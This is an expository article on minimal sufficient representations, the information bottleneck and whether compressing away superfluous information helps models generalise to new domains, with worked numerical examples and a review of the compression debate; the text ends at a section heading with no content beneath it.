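# Minimal and sufficient representations: does discarding irrelevant information help models generalise to new domains?

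## Labels, domains, and what a representation must keep

In machine learning, a representation is what a model computes from its raw input and passes to the part that makes the prediction. A representation is sufficient for a label if it keeps all the input's information about that label, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. Both ideas come from classical statistics. Machine learning researchers adopted them partly because they hoped that a model that discards information its task doesn't need would perform better on data from sources it wasn't trained on.

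The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical one trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

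The failure in that thought experiment also occurs in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran cow photographs through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. They then trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those ten locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Discarding background by hand therefore more than halved the error at new sites, but the error at the old sites fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the ratio between the two rose from about 2.2 to 2.4.

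Newer models that take in both images and text may still rely on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a benchmark for such errors. However, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the background is responsible, because it can also come from confusion between similar classes, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out.

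### The parts of the problem

An encoder turns an input X (here a photograph) into a representation Z, and a classifier predicts the label Y (cow or camel) from Z. Each photograph also comes from a domain D, a source of data with its own distribution, such as a single camera, country or hospital. Many papers call a domain an environment.

Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, describe domain generalisation as the setting where a learner has labelled data from several source domains but no data from the target domain. Arjovsky and colleagues seek the predictor f that minimises the worst-case loss, which is the largest R^e(f) over all environments e, including those that nobody has sampled. Here R^e(f) is the average loss of f in environment e.

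The default method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average error. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The difference is a clue that grass is not part of being a cow, but pooling the pictures discards that clue. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) presents a harder, numerical version of this problem. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the test's three basic environments, and the background signal is a hundred times as strong as the animal's.

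A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every domain. It is spurious if it predicts the label in training through a relation that can change elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with numbers in place of pictures. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus more noise of variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1

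One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Predicting it from X₂ alone gives about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Least squares with both variables puts nearly all the weight on X₂ (0.91 and 0.95), because X₂ is the better predictor in these environments. If an outside intervention sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, that prediction is worthless, and only the rule that uses X₁ alone keeps a bounded error.

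### Information in bits

Three quantities and one inequality make "keeps everything" and "as little else as possible" precise. In the examples, half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and the background matches the animal in 90% of them.

*Entropy*, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty. With two equally common animals, H(Y) is 1 bit.

*Mutual information*, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that knowing B removes, where H(A|B) is what remains on average. Seeing the background leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal, so the background carries 0.53 bits about the label. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, give this a practical reading: I(Y;Z) is how far the log loss falls when the best possible classifier gets to see Z. (The best possible one. A linear classifier may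 be unable to use information that is there.)

*Conditional mutual information*, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is the information B provides about A when C is already known. When the animal is known, the background still provides 0.47 bits about the picture, since one cow in ten is not on grass. Information like this, which is about the input but not the label, is called superfluous in the literature.

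The *data processing inequality* states that if Z depends on Y only through X, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing X can't add information about Y. Suppose a photograph is enough to identify the animal it shows, and so carries 1 bit of information about the label. If an encoder passes on only the background, its output carries 0.53 bits, and no later layer can recover the rest.

### Sufficient and minimal

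Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency around 1920, for statistics computed from a sample. A statistic T is sufficient for an unknown parameter if, once T is known, the distribution of the data no longer depends on that parameter. Toss a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, and the number of heads is sufficient; the order of the tosses adds nothing. The pair "heads in the first fifty, heads in the last fifty" is sufficient too, but wasteful, since adding the two numbers gives the total. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) puts this in terms of partitions: a statistic sorts inputs into groups, and the minimal one makes the coarsest grouping that loses nothing. (The paper adds that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for exponential families. That is too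 strong. What is special about those families is that a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as the sample grows.)

To carry the idea over to representations, put the label where the parameter was and a single input where the sample was. In Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, a representation is sufficient when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal when I(X;Z) is the smallest that any sufficient representation can have. Here is how that works out when every photograph is clear enough for the animal's outline to settle the label:

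| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| background only | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | not sufficient |
| outline and background | 1 bit | 1.47 bits | sufficient, not minimal |
| outline only | 1 bit | 1 bit | minimal sufficient |

*Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (2026) still uses the older definition, in which a minimal representation is a function of every other sufficient one. Dubois and colleagues proved that this agrees with the mutual-information definition when the encoder is deterministic and the variables take finitely many values. The two definitions differ when the encoder adds noise. For example, appending a random coin flip to a minimal Z leaves I(X;Z) unchanged, but the result is no longer a function of every other sufficient representation. For continuous inputs, *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic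 Learning* (2019) concludes that lowering I(X;Z) has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics. Most arguments about learned representations nonetheless rely on the mutual-information definition.

### The posterior, and whose posterior it is

In theory, the posterior, which maps each input x to its label probabilities p(y|x), is always a minimal sufficient representation. It is sufficient because, once those probabilities are known, x gives no further information about the label. It is minimal because any sufficient encoder must keep inputs with different label probabilities apart to avoid losing information about the label, so the posterior can be computed from the encoder's output. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, states the general result that every other sufficient statistic determines the posterior. He also notes that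 the predicted label alone is sufficient only if all inputs with the same predicted label have the same label probabilities, which is usually not the case.

The posterior merges exactly those inputs that share their label probabilities, and a foggy version of the cow example shows what that can mean. Let the outline now match the animal only 90% of the time, the same as the background, with the two kinds of error independent. Four combinations are possible:

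- A cow outline on grass means a cow with probability 0.99.
- A camel outline on sand means a cow with probability 0.01.
- A cow outline on sand and a camel outline on grass both come out at exactly 0.5, so the minimal sufficient representation treats them as the same input.

Merging these pictures is harmless on the training distribution p, but not in a country where the background has nothing to do with the animal. There, a cow outline on sand should mean a cow with probability 0.9, and a camel outline on grass should mean a cow with probability 0.1, but the encoder has merged the two. Half the pictures fall into the merged group, where the classifier can only guess, so its overall accuracy is 70%, compared with 90% using the outline alone. Retraining the classifier on the new country's labels wouldn't help, because Z doesn't contain the distinction.

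Wang and colleagues require the representation to be sufficient within every domain, including unseen ones, so that P(Y|X,Z,D) = P(Y|Z,D) for every D. This encoder fails that requirement. Nobody can check from training data whether an encoder meets it. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, describes a related problem. If the lighting is constant across a dataset, training doesn't push the encoder to become invariant to lighting, and a picture in new light may scramble the other information in the representation.

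### The claim in two steps

The case for minimal representations in new domains is that compression removes nuisances and that removing nuisances lowers error in those domains.

For the first step there is a theorem. Achille and Soatto call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label, so I(Y;N) = 0. They prove that any sufficient Z satisfies

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

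By the data processing inequality, Z can't carry more information about the pair (Y,N) than about X, so I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Since Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) for a sufficient Z. Rearranging gives I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). Each bit of information about X that compression removes from a sufficient Z therefore lowers this bound by one bit, and when X determines Y, a minimal sufficient Z holds no information about nuisances.

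In the cow pictures, the background carries 0.53 bits about the label, so it is not a nuisance under this definition and the bound does not cover it. In everyday use, "nuisance" can also mean a factor that *should* not affect the prediction, and grass is a nuisance in that sense. An argument that treats the two meanings as the same has not shown that the bound applies to the background.

Later work restates the first step with domains in place of nuisances. *MEASURE* (2025), on classifying stages of sleep, has a theorem that a minimal sufficient representation is more domain-invariant than one that is only sufficient. The theorem defines sufficiency relative to a second view of the same data instead of a label. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) cautions that, under this definition, even the minimal representation may still hold information irrelevant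 to the task, particularly when inputs look very different from one domain to the next.

The second step has much less support. *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* argues that a representation which keeps the peculiarities of individual examples risks overfitting. Dubois and colleagues define minimality relative to a chosen family of classifiers. They prove that, if the input determines the label, every classifier in the family that minimises training error on such a representation also reaches the best achievable test loss. But their test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Overfitting to individual examples is also a different failure from relying on grass to recognise cows, because a model that relies on grass can label new pictures from the same pastures perfectly and still miss a cow on a beach.

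### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The literature on new domains uses the word in two further senses, sometimes within a single paper.

One sense of "sufficient" is causal. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, call a feature a sufficient cause if its presence brings about the label, and a necessary cause if the label doesn't hold without it. Cat feet are sufficient for "cat" but not necessary, because a picture may not show the feet. Pointy ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. These definitions describe what would happen if someone changed the feature, which can't be measured in bits. Still, the causal and information-theoretic senses can coincide on a given dataset. If every training picture of a cat shows its feet and no other picture does, then whether cat feet are visible is also a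 minimal sufficient representation, but it fails on new pictures of cats whose feet are hidden.

In the other, ordinary logical sense, a sufficient condition is one that guarantees a conclusion. Wang and colleagues, who extend statistical sufficiency to domains, also use this logical sense when they write that one kind of invariance is "sufficient but not necessary" for another. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) use it throughout their analysis in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. One of their sufficient conditions for success in every domain is that the predictor is optimal in all the training domains and uses an invariant encoder, provided the training data cover every value of the causal factors. They add that such conditions can't be verified with a limited number of training domains, which is all anyone has in practice.

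## What counts as superfluous and domain-specific information

The information that a representation carries beyond its task has an exact expression. It comes from applying the chain rule, in both possible orders, to the information that Z carries about the input and the label together:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

An encoder computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some random noise of its own. Given X, Z therefore adds nothing about the label, so I(Z;Y|X) = 0, which leaves

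I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta et al., 2020) calls the first term predictive information and the second superfluous information. If Z is sufficient, its predictive information equals I(X;Y), so a minimal sufficient representation is a sufficient one with the least superfluous information.

The name "superfluous" is a little misleading, for two reasons. It only ever means superfluous for one particular label. Federici and colleagues prove that if a representation discards anything at all about a discrete input, there is some other label that the input helps to predict and the representation doesn't. (An encoder that keeps only the animal is no use for predicting the landscape.)

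The minimum amount of superfluous information in a sufficient representation isn't always zero. In the foggy cow example, where outline and background each match the animal 90% of the time, the minimal sufficient representation sorts pictures into "almost certainly a cow", "almost certainly a camel" and "undecided". A picture of a cow lands in these groups with probabilities 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18, so the representation carries 0.76 bits of superfluous information. These bits are needed to show how confident the prediction should be, and an encoder that drops them is no longer sufficient. *MEASURE*, which uses a second view of the data instead of the label, defines minimality as having exactly zero superfluous information. A representation that is both sufficient and minimal in that sense may not exist.

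### The part that concerns the domain

Some superfluous information reveals which domain an input came from. Z depends on the domain only through X, so a second use of the chain rule separates that part from the rest:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(Z;D|Y) + I(X;Z|Y,D)

The term I(Z;D|Y) is the domain-specific information. *MEASURE* defines a similar quantity, "excess domain-relevant information", which uses another sample of the same class in place of the label.

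A toy example with four bits shows how the quantities differ. Suppose photographs come equally often from two countries, and cameras in one country tend to give pictures a warm tint.

- The label Y is a fair coin flip (cow or camel).
- The domain D is another fair coin flip, independent of the label.
- The tint equals D with probability 0.9.
- The noise bit is a fair coin flip unrelated to anything else.

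The input X consists of the label, the tint and the noise bit. An encoder can keep any of these:

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Superfluous, I(X;Z\|Y) | Domain-specific, I(Z;D\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label, tint and noise | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.531 bits |
| label and tint | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| label and noise | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| label only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

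A representation that keeps all of X has 2 superfluous bits, of which 0.531 are about the domain. The other 1.469 come from the noise bit and the variation in tint within each country. A representation that keeps only the label has no superfluous information.

The two middle rows have the same I(X;Z), so a penalty on I(X;Z) is the same for both, even though one has lost all its domain-specific information and the other has lost none. Partial compression can therefore leave that information in place, and only compressing as far as the last row guarantees its removal.

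### When domains differ in class balance

In the example so far, the label is independent of the country, so I(Z;D) and I(Z;D|Y) are equal for a representation that keeps the label. If 90% of the pictures from one country instead show cows, against 10% from the other, the animal becomes a clue to the country, with I(Y;D) = 0.531 bits.

Since X determines the label here, any sufficient Z determines it too, and so carries at least 0.531 bits about the domain. This holds even for the representation that keeps the label and nothing else. Reaching I(Z;D) = 0 means giving up part of the label, and two lines show how much. If I(Z;D) = 0, then

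I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,D) = I(Z;D) + I(Z;Y|D) = I(Z;Y|D) ≤ H(Y|D) = 0.469 bits.

A representation that hides the country completely therefore loses more than half of the one bit it was supposed to keep.

I(Z;D|Y) avoids this conflict because it is zero for the label-only representation whatever the class balance. If Z keeps all of X, I(Z;D) is 0.742 bits, of which 0.531 are available from the label and 0.211 are domain-specific. The tint is as closely tied to the country as before, and its domain-specific contribution has dropped from 0.531 to 0.211 bits only because knowing the animal already allows a good guess at the country.

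Both quantities cover only the domains in the data. If every camera in the two training countries has the same lens, lens distortion contributes nothing to either, even though it may differ in a third country.

### How far the nuisance bound reaches

For a sufficient Z, the superfluous information is exactly I(X;Z) − I(X;Y). Achille and Soatto prove that I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) for such a Z and any nuisance N, so Z can't hold more information about a nuisance than it holds superfluous information. They also prove that some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of this bound. In the balanced example, that nuisance is the pair of tint and noise, and both sides of the inequality equal 2 bits. The domain is also a nuisance there, but Z holds only 0.531 bits about it.

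The proof starts from I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N), which holds for any N that affects Z only through X. It needs N to be independent of Y only for the next step, I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y). Without independence, that step weakens to

I(Z;Y|N) ≥ H(Y|N) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y) − I(Y;N),

and for a sufficient Z the bound becomes

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) + I(Y;N).

The last term is zero if N is independent of the label, which gives Achille and Soatto's bound, but their bound can be false if N is correlated with the label. For example, with unequal class balance, the label-only representation has I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) = 0 but carries 0.531 bits about the domain, which is exactly the amount the last term allows.

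The same goes for grass in the cow pictures. An encoder that uses only the animal's outline still carries 0.53 bits about the background, because cows mostly stand on grass. So a positive I(Z;N) for a correlated N doesn't show that the encoder used the grass, and compression can't reduce I(Z;N) to zero without losing information about the label.

Achille and Soatto consider a different definition of "nuisance" that might save the bound, requiring only I(Y;N|X) = 0, but reject it as too weak. When the input determines the label, every variable satisfies that condition, including the label itself. They motivate invariance partly as protection against spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set. But their own definition requires N to be independent of Y in the underlying distribution, so such correlations can only be accidents of a finite sample. The correlation between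 cows and grass is different, because it would persist however many pictures anyone took in the same pastures.

### Bounds and probes

Researchers can calculate all of these quantities in the toy example, but for a trained network they have to estimate them from samples because nobody knows the distribution of Z.

A variational bound replaces an unknown distribution with a learned one. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, use one for superfluous information in networks whose encoder outputs a distribution e(z|x) instead of a single point. A second network, q(z|y), tries to predict the distribution of representations from the label alone. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart distributions are that never goes below zero, satisfies

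E[KL(e(Z|X) ‖ q(Z|Y))] = I(X;Z|Y) + E[KL(p(Z|Y) ‖ q(Z|Y))].

The left-hand side is easy to compute, but it overestimates the superfluous information, and the overestimate grows as the fit of q gets worse. Adilova and colleagues train q together with the encoder and argue that this keeps the overestimate small.

In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, Tran (2026) derives a bound that takes less compute, for an encoder with added Gaussian noise of variance v. The bound is I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log det(I + C/v), where C is the covariance matrix of the encoder's output before the noise is added. Shrinking every coordinate of that output and enlarging the next layer's weights to match lowers the bound without changing what a noise-free network predicts. Tran warns that a small value need not mean the representation is usefully compressed, and reports runs in which extra compression increased the loss on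 held-out data.

Researchers usually measure information about the domain with a probe, a classifier trained to predict D from a frozen Z. The probe's log loss can't fall below H(D|Z), so H(D) minus the log loss on fresh data is a lower bound on I(Z;D), apart from sampling error. In the balanced example, a probe that uses the tint is right 90% of the time and has a log loss of 0.469 bits, which gives the correct value of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

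A probe can reach 90% accuracy in the unbalanced example too, from a representation that keeps only the label. That accuracy should not be reported as leftover domain information, because I(Z;D|Y) is zero. Giving the probe the label along with Z and subtracting its log loss from H(D|Y) corrects the error. H(D|Y) can be calculated by counting how often each class occurs in each domain.

A probe that succeeds on fresh data shows that the information is there, but a probe that fails is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Suppose Z contains a random bit R and a second bit that equals R in one country and its opposite in the other. Neither bit alone gives any information about the country, but together they determine it. Logistic regression on the two bits does no better in log loss than guessing, so a linear probe gives an estimate of 0 bits of information about the country when the true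 value is 1, although a small neural network would learn the pattern.

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a study of how neural representations encode probabilities, distinguishes two ways information can seem to disappear. The network may have deleted it, so that no later stage can recover it, or may have moved it into directions that a given linear readout ignores. Information that has been moved doesn't affect that readout's predictions, but it still counts in full towards I(Z;D|Y), and a newly trained classifier could use it.

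Reconstructing inputs from a representation gives a more visual check of what it retains. Achille and Soatto trained a network to predict 40 attributes from photographs of faces, then trained an image generator to produce faces that match a given representation. As they lowered the limit on the information in the network, the generated faces kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression, but their backgrounds and hairstyles changed. This check has the same weakness as a failed probe, since the generator may miss a detail that the representation still holds.

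### Infinite, constant, or dependent on the bins

Even without estimation error, I(X;Z) can be useless as a measure of compression. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this is the case for deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the input is continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite. If the input is discrete, as when X is drawn from a fixed dataset, I(X;Z) equals H(X) for almost any weights, and training doesn't change it. The network may map a thousand pictures into a tiny region, but each picture still has its own point there, which can be told apart from the others by the later decimal places of its coordinates.

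Domain-specific information, I(Z;D|Y), can't be infinite, because it never exceeds H(D). But an encoder that maps every input to a different point keeps everything the input reveals about the domain, so I(Z;D|Y) stays equal to I(X;D|Y) throughout training. Training such a network can still change how easily a classifier can extract that information. A probe of limited power measures this, and ease of extraction is probably closer to what people want to know in practice.

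To get a finite, changing number for I(X;Z), researchers have to blur the activations. Binning divides each neuron's range into intervals and counts how often each combination occurs. Kernel methods treat each activation as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud, so the estimate depends on the distances between points relative to the width of the clouds. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states that finite values of this kind generally require an additional choice, such as bins, injected noise or a particular estimator. This choice strongly affects the estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues took a network with 4,096 possible inputs and plotted the binned estimate over training for several bin sizes. The curves rose and fell with coarse bins, but approached 12 bits, the full entropy of the input, as the bins shrank.

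### The dispute over compression

This technical problem became a public argument because a theory of deep learning depended on it. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases: the hidden layers first gain information about both the input and the label, then lose information about the input. They attributed the network's good performance on new data to this compression.

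Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The network had tanh units, and the code sorted each unit's output into 30 bins between −1 and 1. The compression phase appeared, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a kernel estimator instead of bins.

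A single neuron that multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh illustrates why. As the weight grows from a small value, the outputs spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all outputs fall into two bins and about 1 bit is left. With ReLU, the positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows, and the estimate keeps rising. The drop for tanh comes from the fixed bins, because the exact output still identifies the input.

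Saxe and colleagues also found networks that compressed but generalised badly, and networks that generalised well without compressing. "Generalise" here means accuracy on new data from the same distribution, so even a consistent link with compression would not have settled anything about new domains. One critic, quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), responded that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". That objection doesn't apply to their purely linear networks, for which they assumed a fixed level of Gaussian noise and calculated the information exactly. These networks didn't compress either. The noise assumption is more open to question, as Saxe and colleagues stress. They describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different mutual information with the input. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information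 Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that compression does occur when the estimator adapts to the network.

One of their experiments bears more directly on superfluous information. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. Over training, information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew. The total, I(X;Z), showed no compression phase. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information without a drop in I(X;Z), and a plot of the total alone will not show this.

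Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, which makes I(X;Z) finite and meaningful. On handwritten digits, a small amount of noise left the number of errors unchanged at about 50. They found that the information falls when representations of inputs from the same class cluster together, because the noise then makes neighbours indistinguishable. Binned estimates on deterministic networks follow the same clustering. On this account, the earlier experiments had measured clustering rather than a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected Saxe and colleagues on one point by showing that a small network with a leaky version of ReLU, which doesn't saturate, did compress.

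Clustering was also a poor guide to performance. In one of the noisy tanh networks, information in the later layers kept falling while the test loss was rising. Adding a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal eliminated the compression and raised test accuracy from 97% to 98%. The difference is small and the task is a toy, but the change is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

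### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

Estimators have improved since then, but Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, conclude that none is accurate everywhere and that no accepted test reveals when one has failed. They do show that neural estimators can be reliable for high-dimensional data if the dependence between the two variables has a low-dimensional structure. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared non-parametric, variational and generative estimators on synthetic and image data with controlled dependence, and found that each type beat the others in some set-ups. Network size is another obstacle, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an estimator designed for convolutional networks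 that did not scale to the widths of VGG and ResNet, two standard image classifiers.

The more convincing recent studies choose networks in which the quantity is finite to begin with. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, use hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. The representation is then discrete, I(X;Z) equals its entropy, and one can estimate it by counting patterns. Even so, counting works only for very small layers. With 10,000 samples it is reliable up to about ten binary neurons. In wider layers nearly every sample produces its own pattern, and the estimate settles at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the truth is. (Goldfeld and colleagues had got almost exactly this value for every layer of a digit classifier, using 10,000 images and two bins per neuron. They read it as a sign that the network gives nearly every image its own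 representation, but it is also the largest value that the method can return.)

Within the reliable range, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks. Most experiments showed compression, with the information ending at least 25% below its peak. In one network for handwritten digits it ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests one binary pattern per digit and is very close to a minimal sufficient representation. But lower information did not consistently go with higher accuracy on held-out data. The relation varied with the task, the architecture and the strength of regularisation.

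Adilova and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with around 500 models of eight architectures, including transformers. They prove that multiplying activations by continuous random noise, a variant of the common training technique dropout, keeps I(X;Z) finite for a broad class of activation functions. Low information can mean that the encoder has drawn inputs of the same class into tight clusters, but it can also come from strong noise alone. Goldfeld and colleagues had already found that the link between information and clustering fails at high noise levels. Across the models that Adilova and colleagues trained, the link was non-linear, and it changed sign under some training settings. They suspect that how well a model generalises influences both information and clustering, which would make generalisation a cause of the correlation rather than its result, but they leave testing this to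 future work.

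## How training removes superfluous information

Ordinary training lowers the prediction error and does nothing directly about what else a representation contains. The information bottleneck (IB) adds a term for that. It seeks the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β is a positive number that sets how much a bit about the label is worth relative to a bit about the input. (Some papers put the multiplier on I(X;Z) instead, so that a large β means strong compression. Here a large β always means weak compression.)

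According to *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, only compression matters as β approaches 0, and only prediction matters as β approaches infinity. But values of β well above 0 are also useless. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so for any β up to 1 the objective can't fall below zero, and a constant Z that carries no information already reaches zero. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) uses this argument to prove that a constant is optimal for every β up to 1.

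When β is above 1, its effect depends on whether the input determines the label. The objective equals I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Z;Y). If the input determines the label, a representation that keeps only the label makes I(X;Z|Y) zero and maximises I(Z;Y), so the minimal sufficient representation is the solution for every β above 1. In the four-bit example, keeping only the label gives 1 − β, while keeping everything gives 3 − β, which is higher by the two superfluous bits.

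If the input leaves some doubt about the label, β can gradually adjust how much information Z keeps. With the foggy photographs, a constant Z stays optimal until β reaches about 1.28. Above that, the best encoder produces a blurred version of the three groups in the minimal sufficient representation, and the blur disappears only as β goes to infinity.

The effect of β is clearest for jointly Gaussian data, where the problem splits into separate pairs, each matching one direction in the input with one in the target. Tavakoli and Bose restate the known solution, in which the encoder keeps nothing from a pair with correlation ρ until β exceeds 1/ρ². It therefore starts to keep information from a pair with ρ² = 0.9 at β = 1.11, and from one with ρ² = 0.5 at β = 2. At β = 4 it keeps about 2.4 bits from the stronger pair and 0.8 from the weaker. The order in which pairs are added depends only on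 correlations in the training distribution, whether or not they hold in a new domain.

### From a table to a network

The original algorithm needs a complete table of the probabilities p(x,y). *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) describes it as a cycle of three updates: recompute how often each z occurs, recompute the label probabilities for each z, then reassign each x to the values of z whose label probabilities resemble its own. No round makes the objective worse, but the cycle can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

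Nobody has such a table for photographs. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces both information terms with bounds that a network can compute from samples:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z, then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise keeps I(X;Z) finite.
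2. A reference distribution r(z), often a standard Gaussian, stands in for the true distribution of Z, which is too hard to compute.
3. The penalty is the average KL divergence from the encoder's output distribution to r. It equals I(X;Z) plus the divergence between the true distribution of Z and r, so it is never smaller than I(X;Z).
4. A classifier q(y|z) predicts the label. Its cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence between the true label probabilities and q, so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is never larger than I(Z;Y). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) derives this line by line.

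Training then minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times the KL penalty, with λ = 1/β. Tavakoli and Bose prove that this loss is never below H(Y|Z) + λ I(X;Z), and equals it only when both the classifier and the reference are exactly right. A low loss therefore guarantees that the true objective is low, but the loss may be high only because the bounds are loose.

For one Gaussian unit and a standard Gaussian reference, the penalty is

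½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats,

and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which means that the unit outputs pure noise whatever the picture. It rises as the mean moves away from zero, and once σ is small, each halving of σ adds nearly one bit.

Suppose the unit has mean +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, with σ = 0.5. The penalty is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits, for each picture. The unit actually carries 0.91 bits, because about 2% of the draws land on the wrong side of zero. The extra 0.27 bits arise because the true distribution of Z has two humps and the reference has one. This looseness has a practical effect. Compared with a constant Z, the unit lowers the total loss only if β is above 1.29, whereas under the exact objective keeping the label is worthwhile as soon as β passes 1. (Some methods aimed at new domains, such as IB-ERM, drop the reference and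 penalise the variance of the representation.)

### A reference for each class

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the superfluous information by minimising I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y). Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), this is the same problem as the ordinary bottleneck with γ = β − 1, so it has the same exact solutions. The bound is different because Fischer trains a reference b(z|y) for each class instead of a single reference r(z). Adilova and colleagues use the same bound to measure superfluous information.

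In the single-unit example, the references for cows and camels can each match the encoder's output for that animal exactly. The penalty then drops from 1.18 bits to zero, while the unit still carries 0.91 bits about the animal. Fischer points out that zero is therefore a meaningful target, whereas the VIB penalty does not show how much more compression is possible.

A sufficient representation always keeps some superfluous information when the inputs leave the label in doubt, as the foggy photographs do. Fischer responds that common image datasets give each distinct image a single label, so a powerful enough model can often remove nearly all of it.

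Fischer hypothesises that several failures of neural networks come from retaining too much information about the training data. He reports that his models are more accurate, better calibrated and more resistant to adversarial attacks, and that they fail to learn randomly labelled data, which he thinks is the right behaviour. He also reports that they detect out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than other models. Detection would mean flagging the cow on the beach as unfamiliar, which doesn't require recognising it as a cow.

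### Counting only what a classifier can use

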